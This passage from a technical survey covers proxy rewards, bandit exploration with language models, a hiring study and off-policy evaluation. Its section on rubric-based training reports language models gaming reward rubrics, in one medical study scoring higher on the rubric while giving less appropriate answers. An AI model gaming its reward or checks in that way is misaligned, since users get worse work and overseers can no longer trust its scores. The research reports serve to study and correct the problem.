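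On the news site, with a minimum accuracy of 0, a proxy of x + 0.05y still drives accuracy to 0. Any weight below 1/19 does so, because raising accuracy from 0 reduces clicks at a rate of 1/19 of a unit per unit of accuracy. With a weight of 0.1, accuracy ends at 0.86. Cross and colleagues emphasise that they prove only that harmful proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) predicts a milder outcome. Its model has an agent that partly shares the designer's goals and divides limited effort among several kinds of quality, only some of which the designer evaluates. Suppose there are two equally valuable kinds, one evaluated and one not, quality is the square root of effort, and the agent gives the unevaluated kind half the weight of the other. The unevaluated kind then receives 20% of the effort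 instead of 50%, and total quality is only about 5% below the best possible. The agent neglects the unevaluated kind completely only if it does not care about that kind at all, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a lower bound on how much information a safe reward must contain. The bound multiplies a factor that grows as good outcomes become rarer by 1/p, where p is the highest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. They argue that the bound is prohibitively large in practice. But if the safety threshold is 0.5, the value of optimizing an unrelated reward is about 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bound is only about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. It becomes prohibitive only if good outcomes are far rarer or p is far smaller.

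The bound also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one is bad doesn't help predict the others. A second version allows perfect generalization within groups of outcomes but none between them. A designer who can correctly assume that values are linear in a few features would need much less information. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting how hard the agent optimizes can make a reward useful even if it contains very little information.

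Experiments with language models show both omission and poor weighting. Developers often train these models with rubrics, weighted lists of criteria that another model checks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines 12,956 criteria and finds that 90.2% of the weight rewards an answer for containing something. During training, answers came to meet more of these criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of the criteria about what to leave out (49.6%, down from 51.6%). This small decline looks more like Wang and Huang's partial neglect than a collapse. But it covers only faults listed in the rubric, and it is much harder to list every way an answer can mislead than every fact it should contain.

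*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a more serious failure in medicine. As training raised the model's coverage of the rubric, its answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's, as judged by physicians' criteria not used in training. The reward added up weighted criteria, so the model could make up for missing a critical point by meeting several easy ones. Grouping the criteria into dimensions that an answer must satisfy jointly made the answers more appropriate without reducing coverage.

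## Experiments in which a language model supplies the structure

So far, people have chosen the features, distances and rewards. When actions are pieces of text or have names, a pretrained language model can supply much of this structure, because its training data contain a lot of information about which words, films or drugs are similar. The learner then uses the model's judgments about untried actions, which usually nobody has written down.

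### Text as an action space

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible responses of 20 tokens. A pretrained model gives almost all of them negligible probability. But even if only ten tokens are plausible at each step, 10²⁰ responses remain, so the learner still needs an assumption about how their rewards are related.

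Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, combine the two. The context is a prompt x and the action is a response y. The learner can draw responses from a base model π_ref and can ask for the reward of any response it has drawn. It tries to maximise average reward minus β times a penalty for departing from the base model. The candidate policies have the linear softmax form,

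π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)·exp(θ·φ(x, y)/β).

Such a policy multiplies the base model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the predicted reward. The best policy has this form if rewards are linear in the features φ, and so does a neural network in which training changes only the last layer.

C measures coverage as the largest ratio of a response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the base model, so a large C means poor coverage. Suppose one response has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and β is 0.05. If the base model produces the good response once in a million samples, the best policy raises its probability to 99.8%, and C is about a million. If the base model produces it once in a trillion samples, the best policy raises its probability to only 0.05%, because the penalty for raising it further outweighs the reward. A learner that never finds this response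 then loses only about 0.00002 under the objective. The designer who chooses β therefore decides how improbable a good response can be before missing it hardly counts as a loss.

### Why exploration needs coverage

Foster and colleagues count reward queries and samples separately. An earlier method, XPO, needs few reward queries even when coverage is poor, but it has no known efficient implementation. They prove that poor coverage has a cost that no algorithm can avoid. With rewards between 0 and 1, any algorithm that asks for the rewards of fewer than an eighth of all responses must, in the worst case, draw a number of samples of order

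min{C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2)}.

In the proof, one hidden response has a high reward, and the learner sees a response's features only when it samples that response. The learner can either sample from the base model until the hidden response appears, which takes about C draws, or guess weights θ that make the response likely, which takes a number of guesses that grows exponentially with d. So linear structure lets a learner recognise good responses after few trials, but does not help it find one that the base model almost never produces.

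Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few reward queries and a number of samples that grows in proportion to C.

1. For each prompt, draw many pairs of responses from the base model and compute the difference between their features. Ask for the two rewards only if the data so far say little about this difference, as measured by the width w(a) from linear bandits. The number of such pairs stays limited however many samples the learner draws.
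2. Fit the weights θ to the observed reward differences by least squares.
3. Draw a comparison response from the base model, then draw further responses and accept each with a probability proportional to exp(its predicted advantage over the comparison/β). If the pairs from step 1 do not cover the difference in features, set the predicted advantage to 0.
4. Ask for the rewards of the accepted response and the comparison, add them to the data, and return to step 2.

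With d = 100, β = 0.05 and a tolerated loss of 0.05, the bound is about 4 million reward queries. If C is a million, the bound on samples is about 6 × 10²¹, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem shows which quantities matter, but it is far from a practical guarantee.

The zero in step 3 is a judgment about untried actions. An unfamiliar response keeps the relative weight that the base model gave it, so the judgment is neither optimistic nor pessimistic.

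Coverage can be much better for single tokens than for whole responses. If the best policy doubles the probability of each of 100 tokens, the ratio is 2 for each token but 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰, for the response. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm whose running time depends on the token ratio, provided that the best policy has the linear softmax form at every token. Linear rewards for whole responses do not guarantee that form.

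The lower bound and the guarantee for SpannerSampling do not rely on an unproven hardness assumption, but a further theorem does. It states that algorithms cannot be efficient in both data and computing time if they explore only with linear softmax policies, as methods that merely modify the training objective do. Foster and colleagues concluded that XPO cannot run efficiently with linear softmax policies. The theorem's proof assumes the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis. The 3-SAT algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic released in October 2026 refuted that hypothesis, so the conclusion about XPO no longer has a proof. The refutation does not, however, provide an efficient version of XPO.

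### Measurements of logit rank

The linear softmax model assumes that d features are enough. Whether real language models have such a compact structure is partly an empirical question, which Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) studied in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* using large tables. Each row corresponds to a history (the beginning of a text), and each column to a future (a possible continuation) paired with a candidate for the token after it. The entry is the log probability that the model gives this token after the history and the future, minus the average log probability over all tokens. A model has low logit rank if a few hidden factors can rebuild every such table. A short list of numbers can then summarise any history.

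The tables had up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, with the 50 most likely next tokens for each future. The i-th singular value of a table, which measures how much the i-th factor contributes, was roughly proportional to i^(−α). The exponent α was about 0.536 for OLMo-7b, an open model, and slightly above 1/2 for most other trained models. For an untrained OLMo-1b, it was about 0.374.

The threshold of 1/2 matters because the squared error left after r factors is the sum of i^(−2α) over all later factors. When α is above 1/2, this sum is finite even for an infinite table, so a fixed number of factors achieves a given accuracy. When α is below 1/2, the number of factors needed grows in proportion to the size of the table. Training therefore appears to create the low-rank structure.

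A fixed number of factors can still be very large. If the power law with α = 0.536 continued indefinitely, removing half of the squared error would take about 8,600 factors, and removing 90% would take about 4 × 10¹³. A linear model with a few hundred features would then miss much of the variation.

In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), the same three researchers, Golowich, Liu and Shetty, later proved that a learner can construct a good approximation of a model with low logit rank in polynomial time by querying its next-token probabilities. The proof requires the error of the best rank-d approximation to the model's logit table to fall as a high power of 1/d. In their measurements on OLMo2-1b, the error fell only as 1/d^0.1, so halving it requires a d about 1,000 times as large.

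All these tables contain predictions of text. A table of rewards may have a much higher rank, since one false sentence can ruin an otherwise typical answer.

### Semantic bandits

A language model can also act as the learner. It reads the names of the actions and the rewards so far, then chooses the next action. An ordinary bandit algorithm ignores the names, but a language model may have strong expectations about them. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, tested how these expectations affect exploration.

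Their main experiment had three actions with mean rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and each run lasted ten rounds. The prompt listed how often the model had chosen each action and the average reward it had observed. There were three scenarios: an explicit bandit problem, a farmer choosing a field, and a shop recommending clothes. The actions had one of four types of label:

- random strings such as "f4tjo5"
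- adjectives with a positive, neutral or negative tone
- ranks, from "Highest Reward" to "Lowest Reward"
- names that call on general knowledge, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert"

Helpful labels matched the rewards. To make misleading labels, Austin and colleagues swapped those of the best and worst actions. They ran each condition ten times with Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

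The table gives normalized regret when the rewards have no noise, where 0 means always choosing the best action and 1 means always choosing the worst. The optimistic algorithm UCB1 scores 0.15. Its regret comes from trying each action once, after which it stays with the best. Choosing at random would score 0.5 on average.

| Learner | Random strings (bandit) | Rank labels (bandit), helpful | Rank labels (bandit), misleading | Clothing names, helpful | Clothing names, misleading |
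|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With helpful rank labels, Qwen chose the best action in every round, so its perfect score is no evidence that it can learn from rewards. With misleading labels, it tried only 1.7 of the three actions on average and did worse than random choice. If rank labels are either all correct or swapped to mislead, following them as Qwen did beats UCB1 over ten rounds only when they are correct more than 81% of the time.

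Gemini explored much more, and adjectives had no effect on it in the noiseless tests. But names could mislead it when they fitted its knowledge of the world. In one run with a customer in a cold climate, the model had received a reward of 25 for a flannel shirt and 50 for a medium-weight T-shirt, but had not tried the tank top, which had a reward of 75. In its written reasoning, it called the tank top "objectively the worst choice" for the cold. It then went back to the flannel shirt because it suited the climate, despite the low reward. The model never tried the tank top, so it never saw the reward that would have corrected it.

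Austin and colleagues count any influence of the labels as a departure from reward-driven choice, which is a strict standard. Most shops would not want a recommender to test tank tops on customers in cold weather, and a label that reads "Lowest Reward" is information in the prompt, even though it is false. The experiment is better evidence of how heavily the models weight such information than of whether they should use it at all. That weight is hard to defend in this setting, because one trial would have settled the question and added at most a tenth of the largest possible regret.

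#### Negative rewards

Subtracting 100 from every reward makes the rewards −25, −50 and −75. The gaps between them stay the same, so the problem is unchanged for UCB1, but the language models explored far more. With misleading rank labels in the bandit scenario, Qwen's regret fell from 0.79 to 0.17 and OLMo's from 0.79 to 0.28. With misleading clothing names, Gemini's fell from 0.56 to 0.27. The extra exploration also removed most of the benefit of good labels. With helpful rank labels, Qwen's regret rose from 0.00 to 0.15.

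In a second experiment, Austin and colleagues forced the first choice to be the action with the favoured label and varied its reward from −2 to 2. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to switch to another action when the reward was negative. Gemini showed this effect only with clothing names. The size of the reward had no consistent influence.

They suggest that the models compare rewards with a scale familiar from their training data. A Gaussian process with a prior mean of 0 behaves similarly, since it predicts a lower reward for an untried action than for one with a reward of 25, and a higher reward than for one with a reward of −25. A designer can see and change the prior mean of a Gaussian process, but has to infer a language model's from its behaviour.

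#### Warnings

Austin and colleagues also tested prompts warning that action names might be misleading, with or without an instruction to explore. The table shows the regret in five conditions.

| Model and labels | No warning | Warning | Warning and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, helpful ranks (bandit) | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Qwen, misleading ranks (bandit) | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, misleading field names | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
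| OLMo, misleading clothing names | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Gemini, misleading clothing names | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The warning alone helped Gemini a lot, made almost no difference to OLMo, and coincided with higher regret for Qwen on the farm. The instruction to explore worked more reliably, but it mostly replaces the model's own judgment about when to explore, and it makes results somewhat worse when the labels are good. A designer who knew which labels were misleading could remove them instead.

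#### How far the results generalize

With ten runs per condition, small differences between scores mean little, but a rise from 0.00 to 0.79 is too large to be chance. Comparisons between the models are less secure because Qwen and OLMo could use only 150 tokens for reasoning, while Gemini had no limit, which may explain part of its advantage. Model size alone does not explain the results, since regret in the bandit scenario with misleading ranks was 0.95 for the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, 0.49 for the one with 14 billion and 0.79 for the one with 32 billion.

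Three actions are also very few. When misleading ranks were used with five actions instead of three, Gemini's regret in the bandit scenario rose from 0.27 to 0.60, and it tried only 2.67 of the five on average. Part of this rise is unavoidable, because if the five rewards are evenly spaced, trying each action once adds 0.25 to regret instead of 0.15. Qwen and OLMo got worse in some scenarios and better in others. With millions of actions, any learner must leave most of them untried, so it would have to rely even more on names or some other structure. These experiments show that a prior can override easily available evidence in some models, but they do not give an error rate for stronger models or for realistic tasks.

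### Letting a model propose the actions

One way to limit the damage is to have a language model suggest actions and an ordinary bandit algorithm choose among them. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested this by asking a model for a short list of K candidates and then running UCB1 on the list for 1,000 rounds.

The first task was to recommend films to each of 943 users from a catalogue of 1,682. Each recommendation earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the table gives the average total reward per user.

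| Source of the candidates | K = 10 | K = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 672 | 678 |
| Mistral-7B | 735 | 675 |
| Random films | 570 | 600 |
| One random film per genre | – | 617 |

The models' lists earned 18% and 29% more than random lists of ten films, and about 10% more than the genre-based list of 19. But users had rated only about 6% of user-film pairs, and Harris and Slivkins filled in the rest with soft-impute, an algorithm that favours low-rank tables. Most of the rewards in the test are therefore predictions based on a structural assumption. The result could differ for users whose tastes do not fit a low-rank pattern.

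In a second task, GPT-4o proposed titles for research papers after reading their abstracts. The reward was the similarity between a proposed title and the real one, measured by a separate text-embedding model. With five candidates, the average reward was 0.83 for experimental particle physics and 0.68 for general relativity. A method that selected relevant titles from other papers scored 0.52 and 0.40. GPT-4o had an advantage because it could write a new title, while the other method had to reuse one. Harris and Slivkins used papers that appeared after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the answers.

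They also tested how well models choose the best action from past data. GPT-5-mini always chose correctly when there were five actions and no context. On a harder task with text contexts and nonlinear rewards, every model tested, including GPT-5.2, did worse than linear regression, which found the best action only 70% of the time. Together with the semantic bandits, this suggests using a model's knowledge to propose actions and a statistical method to weigh the rewards, at least for models of this generation.

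The bandit algorithm can correct a model's ranking of the candidates, but it can't add an action that the model left out. If the best film on the list earns 0.75 per round and the best in the catalogue earns 0.95, the learner loses 0.2 in every round, however long it runs. Similarly, if the list in the clothing example had left out the tank top, the algorithm could never have corrected the model's error. Asking a model for candidates resembles choosing the reference distribution for smooth regret, because the learner competes with the best of what the model tends to suggest. An action that the model suggests once in a million times is unlikely to appear among ten candidates.

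### Exploring with a model's representations

Instead of judging which actions are good, a model can supply a measure of which ones differ. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, used this for tasks where checking a response is expensive. Their method, RepExp, first draws a large pool of responses to a question. It describes each response by the average of the network's last-layer activations over all tokens, reduced to 512 numbers h. It picks the first response at random and then repeatedly adds the one with the highest value of

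hᵀ(λI + Σ h_j h_jᵀ)⁻¹h,

where the sum runs over the responses already chosen. This is the squared width w(a)² from linear bandits. RepExp has no estimate of reward, so it simply selects the response about which a linear model would be most uncertain.

With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, RepExp improved efficiency by over 50% compared with random selection from the pool on two sets of mathematics problems, a programming benchmark and a number puzzle. Tuyls and colleagues measured efficiency by the number of responses they had to check before finding a correct one. In most cases, the gains were larger for stronger models and harder questions, and the method sometimes made results worse for weak models such as Qwen-2.5-0.5B. Building the representation by averaging over all tokens was more than twice as efficient as using only the last token.

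RepExp failed when the pool came from high-temperature sampling, which makes improbable tokens more likely. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent responses look novel without being correct. The method therefore depends on the base model both to fill the pool with plausible responses and to tell them apart.

RepExp's largest gain came from a test on proteins. A generative model produced 2,048 sequences for each of many lengths, and a sequence counted as plausible if both of its scores from a structure-prediction program were above 0.8. Random selection needed 240.3 checks on average to find a plausible sequence, and RepExp needed 6.7. Plausible sequences were evidently rare in these pools and had unusual representations, which is the ideal case for a method that looks for outliers. No laboratory tested whether the proteins work.

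Tuyls and colleagues added the same bonus to the reward while training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics. On problems from a 2024 competition, the resulting model solved as many with 80 attempts per problem as a model trained without the bonus solved with 256.

In all these tests, a bad response only wastes one check. The same rule would be dangerous where a bad action does harm, because it favours the actions least like those already tried.

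### Covariances and kernels written by a model

A language model can also supply a single component of a conventional algorithm. In semi-bandit problems, it could estimate the covariances between the parts' rewards before there are any data, for example by judging which news articles appeal to the same readers.

Five articles whose click rewards each have a variance of 1/4 illustrate how large the errors can be. If the model gives their correlations as zero when the rewards are perfectly correlated, the learner's interval for their sum is too narrow by a factor of √5, and a nominal 95% interval contains the truth only about 62% of the time. The opposite error makes the interval too wide by the same factor, which wastes trials. The learner can correct either mistake, unlike a missing candidate, because it observes each article's reward and can replace the model's covariances with estimates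 from data. Any benefit from the model's covariances should therefore be largest in the early rounds.

Kernels are harder to correct. RepExp already uses one supplied by a model, since its bonus is, up to a constant, the variance of a Gaussian process whose kernel is the product h·h' of two responses' representations. A model could also choose a kernel's formula or length scale from a written description of the task. As in the earlier example with two actions, that choice can determine whether an untried action counts as safe, without any evidence from the data. A language model that has read about a drug may well choose better than a default setting. But if it wrongly assumes that the drug's effects change slowly with the dose, the learner will be too confident about untried doses.

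## Evidence from records of real decisions

In a simulation, researchers know the reward of every action, including those the learner never tries. A company's records contain rewards only for the actions someone took. Researchers can still use these records to see which options a different learner would have chosen, but they need further assumptions to estimate how well those choices would have turned out.

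### Job applicants as untried actions

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) uses 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. The firm's recruiters reject 95% of applicants after reading their applications, and about 90% of interviews do not lead to a hire. One can treat each applicant as an action. Interviewing someone has a reward of 1 if the firm makes an offer and the applicant accepts, and 0 otherwise. An applicant whom nobody interviews is an untried action.

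The features cover education, work experience, type of job, race, ethnicity and gender. Li and colleagues trained a logistic model on the 2,617 applicants whom the firm interviewed before 2018, and applied it in two ways to the 39,947 applications from January 2018 to April 2019. The supervised learner picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The optimistic learner adds a bonus for uncertainty, which is 1.96 times the width w(a) from linear bandits, computed after subtracting each feature's average. Applicants with rare features therefore get a larger bonus. Each learner picked as many applicants each month as the recruiters had, and updated its model after every 100 applications.

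| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% (observed) |
| Supervised learner | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Optimistic learner | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

The two learners began with the same features, data and predictions, so they initially chose different people only because they treated uncertainty differently. Those choices then made their training data diverge. Neither learner was instructed to increase diversity. When a quota instead required the supervised learner to match the composition of the applicant pool in every batch of 100, its estimated yield fell to about 10%.

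The bonus rewards rarity, whatever the applicant's group, and shrinks as data accumulate. In a simulation where the hiring rate of Black applicants rose to 100%, the optimistic learner detected the change much sooner than the supervised one, which had interviewed too few Black applicants to detect it. When a minority group's hiring rate fell instead, the optimistic learner drastically cut the number it selected from that group.

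The designer's choice of features affects which applicants count as rare, and therefore which ones the learner treats as uncertain. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the features for the same applicants, the Black and Hispanic share of the optimistic learner's selections fell from 24% to 14%, while the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Asian applicants made up more than half of the pool, so including race gave them a very common feature, which lowered their bonuses. Without race in the model, their less common educational and work backgrounds stood out more.

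### Three ways to handle missing outcomes

The records contain every applicant's demographic details, so the first column of the table needs no outcome data. The second column does need it, but outcomes are missing for many of the people the learners chose because the firm never interviewed them. Li and colleagues approached this problem in three ways.

The simplest method is to look only at applicants who were interviewed. Among them, those with high scores from either learner were more likely to be hired, while the recruiters' preferences, inferred from their past choices, were almost unrelated to hiring. When the supervised model and a model of the recruiters disagreed, the firm hired 17–20% of the applicants the supervised model rated higher and 5–8% of those the recruiter model rated higher. Extending this result to applicants who were not interviewed assumes that the same pattern holds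 among them. It would not hold if recruiters had already screened out weak candidates whom the algorithm scored highly.

The estimates in the table come from reweighting. If recruiters interviewed 2% of applicants with certain features, each of those interviewees stands in for 50 similar applicants. This assumes that the data include all the useful information recruiters had, and that every kind of applicant the learner picks had some chance of an interview. The second assumption seems to hold, since no estimated chance of an interview was at or near zero. The first is plausible because recruiters never met the applicants at this stage, but they did see some details the model lacked. For example, they could see which university someone had attended, while the model had only broad categories such as the university's rank.

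The third method allows recruiters to have such hidden information. The firm assigned applicants to screeners at random, and a screener at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th, so some applicants got an interview only because their screener was lenient. Among these marginal applicants, the firm more often hired those with high scores from either learner. The method assumes that the screener affects the outcome only by granting or refusing the interview, and that strict and lenient screeners rank applicants in much the same order. It provides no evidence about applicants whom even the most lenient screener would reject.

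The random assignment also provides a check on the reweighting. If recruiters had useful hidden information, the few applicants whom strict screeners passed should have done better in interviews than the larger number whom lenient screeners passed, but they did not.

These results are good evidence that both learners would have found more people the firm wanted to hire. A yield of 32% means about three interviews per hire instead of ten, but the size of the improvement is less certain, because if candidates compete for a limited number of vacancies, a stronger group of interviewees would lower each one's chance. The reward is the firm's decision, so a learner trained on it will reproduce any bias in how the firm judges interviews. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the algorithms improve hiring by the firm's standard. They could not train a model on job performance, because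 only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had performance ratings.

### What a replay leaves out

Li and colleagues tested these algorithms by replaying them on records, not by using them to choose real interviewees. A learner therefore received an outcome only when it chose an applicant whom the recruiters had also interviewed. In their example, a learner selects 50 theatre majors of whom the firm interviewed five, so it gets five outcomes instead of the 50 it would get in live use. Its estimates for theatre majors stay uncertain for longer, and it keeps giving them large exploration bonuses. If the five were also better than the other 45 in ways the data do not record, its estimate for the whole group would be too high.

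Part of the main result, the optimistic learner's 24.3% Black and Hispanic share, may therefore reflect bonuses that would have shrunk faster in live use, although the share showed no clear decline over the 16 months. Once the bonuses had shrunk, the share would depend on how often the firm hired the people selected. As of their last revision, Li and colleagues had found no reports in industry surveys of firms using bandit algorithms for hiring.

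### Reweighting with many actions

The reweighting in the hiring study is a case of inverse propensity scoring (IPS), the standard way to judge a new policy from logs that an old policy produced. Suppose the logs contain n records, each with a context x_i, an action a_i and a reward r_i. If the old policy chose actions with probabilities π_0(a | x) and the new one would use π(a | x), the estimated average reward of the new policy is

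(1/n)·Σ [π(a_i | x_i)/π_0(a_i | x_i)]·r_i.

An action that the new policy would choose ten times as often as the old one gets a weight of ten. The estimate is correct on average, provided the old policy gave some probability to every action the new one might choose.

When there are many actions, an estimate that is correct on average can still be far off for any one set of logs. Suppose a news site has logged 10,000 visits, each with one of 1,000 articles chosen at random, and wants to estimate the click rate of a policy that always shows article A. About ten records show A, and each has a weight of 1,000. If 5% of visitors click on A, the logs contain 0.5 clicks on A on average. Each click adds 10% to the estimate, so the estimate can never be 5%. It is 0 with a probability of about 61%, 10% with a probability of about 30%, and higher otherwise.

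*Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) reports simulations in which the mean squared error of IPS grew more than 300-fold when the number of actions rose from 10 to 5,000, with the number of records fixed. Without further structure, no estimator can improve on IPS by more than a constant factor in the worst case, much as no bandit learner can improve on √(KT) regret by more than a constant factor.

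Actions that never appear in the logs add nothing to the sum, so IPS in effect gives them a reward of 0. The meaning of that 0 depends on how the designer measures reward. Suppose a new policy would give some patients a drug that is not in the logs. The estimate treats the drug as always lethal if recovery counts as 1 and death as 0, but as harmless if no change counts as 0 and death as −1.

### Pooling records of similar items

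Saito and Joachims reduce the error by pooling records of items that have the same description, or embedding, such as a product's brand, price and category. Their estimator, marginalized IPS (MIPS), replaces the probability of each action with the probability of its embedding e:

(1/n)·Σ [p(e_i | x_i, π)/p(e_i | x_i, π_0)]·r_i.

If the 1,000 articles fall into ten equally large topics and each article's embedding is its topic, the estimate for article A now uses about 1,000 records, each with a weight of 10. This estimate is typically within one percentage point of the topic's average click rate.

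Whether that is also A's click rate depends on an assumption called no direct effect, which requires that once the context and the embedding are known, the reward does not depend on which action was taken. The same judgment is built into a linear bandit when two actions have the same φ(a). MIPS also requires the old policy to have used every embedding that the new one would use, but not every action, so it can assign a value to actions that nobody has tried.

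Suppose a clinic describes drugs by class and price, and drugs A and B have the same description. The reward is 1 if a patient recovers without serious harm, which happens for 80% of patients on A but only 20% on B. The clinic has given A to 95% of patients and B to 5%, and now considers giving everyone B.

- IPS gives each record of B a weight of 20 and ignores the records of A. Its average estimate is 0.05 × 20 × 0.2 = 0.2, which is correct.
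- Under MIPS, both policies always choose the same embedding, so every record has a weight of 1. The average estimate is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77.

With more records, the clinic's estimate would still settle near 0.77 instead of the true value, 0.2. Saito and Joachims prove a formula for this bias that multiplies three things for each pair of actions: how hard it is to tell them apart from the embedding, how much their rewards differ, and how differently the new policy weights them. Here it gives (0.95 × 0.05) × (0.8 − 0.2) × (20 − 0) = 0.57, which is the gap between 0.77 and 0.2. The bias vanishes if the new policy is the same as the old one, so MIPS is least reliable for policies that depart most from past practice.

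### Tests of MIPS

With 10,000 simulated records and an embedding that captured everything relevant, the mean squared error of IPS was 1.38 times that of MIPS for 10 actions and 12.38 times for 5,000. Saito and Joachims then hid parts of a 20-part embedding. MIPS did best with four parts hidden, because the reduction in variance outweighed the added bias. They therefore recommend SLOPE, a procedure that deliberately drops parts of the embedding to reduce the total error.

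This makes sense if the goal is to estimate a policy's average reward. But a feature might mark products that seriously harm customers and make up one recommendation in a thousand. If the harm lowers the reward from 0.5 to −1, it lowers the policy's average by only 0.0015. Keeping the feature would barely improve the estimate of the average, so a procedure that selects features only for that purpose may drop it.

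They also tested MIPS on logs from a large online fashion shop. The shop had shown randomly chosen items to some visitors and items chosen by Thompson sampling to others. Thompson sampling is a bandit algorithm that picks each action with the probability that it is the best, given the data so far. The log describes each of 240 items by four features, including price, brand and category, and records clicks as the reward. They could therefore check estimates made from the random group's data against the clicks the bandit actually received. MIPS with SLOPE was more accurate than IPS in about 80% of resampled data sets, while MIPS with all four features did about as well as IPS.

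This is evidence that embeddings can help, but only under easy conditions. With 100,000 records and 240 items, each item had appeared about 400 times, so the test did not include untried actions.

### Correcting or learning the embedding

Shimizu and Forastiere (2023), in *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces*, call the assumption of no direct effect unrealistic. Their estimator, MDR, starts with a reward model's prediction for the new policy, then corrects that prediction using the model's errors on the logged actions, weighted as in MIPS. The estimate is right on average if either the MIPS assumptions hold or the reward model is perfect.

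When both fail, some bias remains. Suppose the clinic's reward model is right about drug A but predicts 0.5 for B. The estimate for the new policy starts at 0.5, and the correction is 0.05 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.015, which gives 0.485. This is closer to the true value of 0.2 than 0.77 is, but still more than double it. The correction is small because the records of B are pooled with those of A, where the model makes no error. In simulations, MDR had lower bias and variance than MIPS. Shimizu and Forastiere did not test it on real logs.

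Another response is to learn the embedding from the rewards. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Cief, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2023) trains a simple reward model and uses its internal description of each action as the embedding for MIPS. The model can predict rewards poorly and still group actions usefully. In one simulation with 1,000 actions, using the model's predictions directly gave a mean squared error of 62.3, compared with 0.70 for IPS and 0.55 for MIPS with the learned embedding. On 10,000 records from the fashion shop, MIPS with the learned embeddings beat IPS in about 75% of resampled data sets, and MIPS with SLOPE beat it in about 65%.

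Cief and colleagues also show that their method closely resembles kernel regression, in which a logged reward counts for more if its action is close to the one being evaluated. The data now determine the distances, which could separate drugs A and B if both appear often enough. But if an item has no records, there are no rewards to help place it, so the method must rely on features that somebody supplied. Their motivating example, a shoe that the shop has never recommended to one type of customer, is easier because other customers' responses can help to place it.

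Two items may also be alike for one customer and different for another. In *Context-Action Embedding Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, Chandak, Liu and Lee (2025) therefore learn embeddings that depend on both the context and the action, and choose them to minimise the error of MIPS. Their estimator had a lower mean squared error than the alternatives on one synthetic and one real data set.

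### Policies learned from logs

Designers often use these estimators to search for a new policy as well as to evaluate a given one. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, works out which policy would score highest under each estimator if the logs were unlimited. With rewards between 0 and 1, the highest-scoring policy under IPS chooses the best action among those the old policy sometimes chose. Under MIPS, it chooses from the group of actions with the best average reward in the logs, and which action it picks within that group doesn't affect its score. In the clinic, a learner that maximised MIPS would therefore have no basis for choosing between drug A and drug B.

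Aouali argues that with huge action sets, the accuracy of the estimate of a policy's value matters less than whether a computer can find the policy that maximises that estimate. On recommendation data sets with 60,000 to a million items, simple objectives that train a policy to imitate the logged choices, with more weight on those that earned high rewards, led to better policies than the more elaborate estimators did.

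The simplest of these objectives favours choosing each action with a probability proportional to its reward times its frequency in the logs. An action with reward 0.6 that makes up 90% of the records is then 60 times as likely as one with reward 0.9 that makes up 1%. A clipped version corrects for frequency but still discounts actions whose frequency is below a chosen threshold. In both versions, an action missing from the logs has zero probability, so the learner avoids untried actions without estimating how uncertain it is about them.

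### Rare actions and missing ones

Records can show that an embedding wrongly treats two items as similar if both items appear in them. With 10,000 patients, the clinic would have about 500 records of drug B, and the difference between recovery rates of 80% and 20% would be unmistakable. The comparison is fair if doctors chose between the drugs at random or for reasons recorded in the data. If they gave B only to the sickest patients and did not record the severity of illness, the records would make B look worse than it is.

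Rare harms are harder to find. Even if none of 500 patients had a certain side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. With a million actions and a few million records, most actions have been tried too few times to rule out even common harms.

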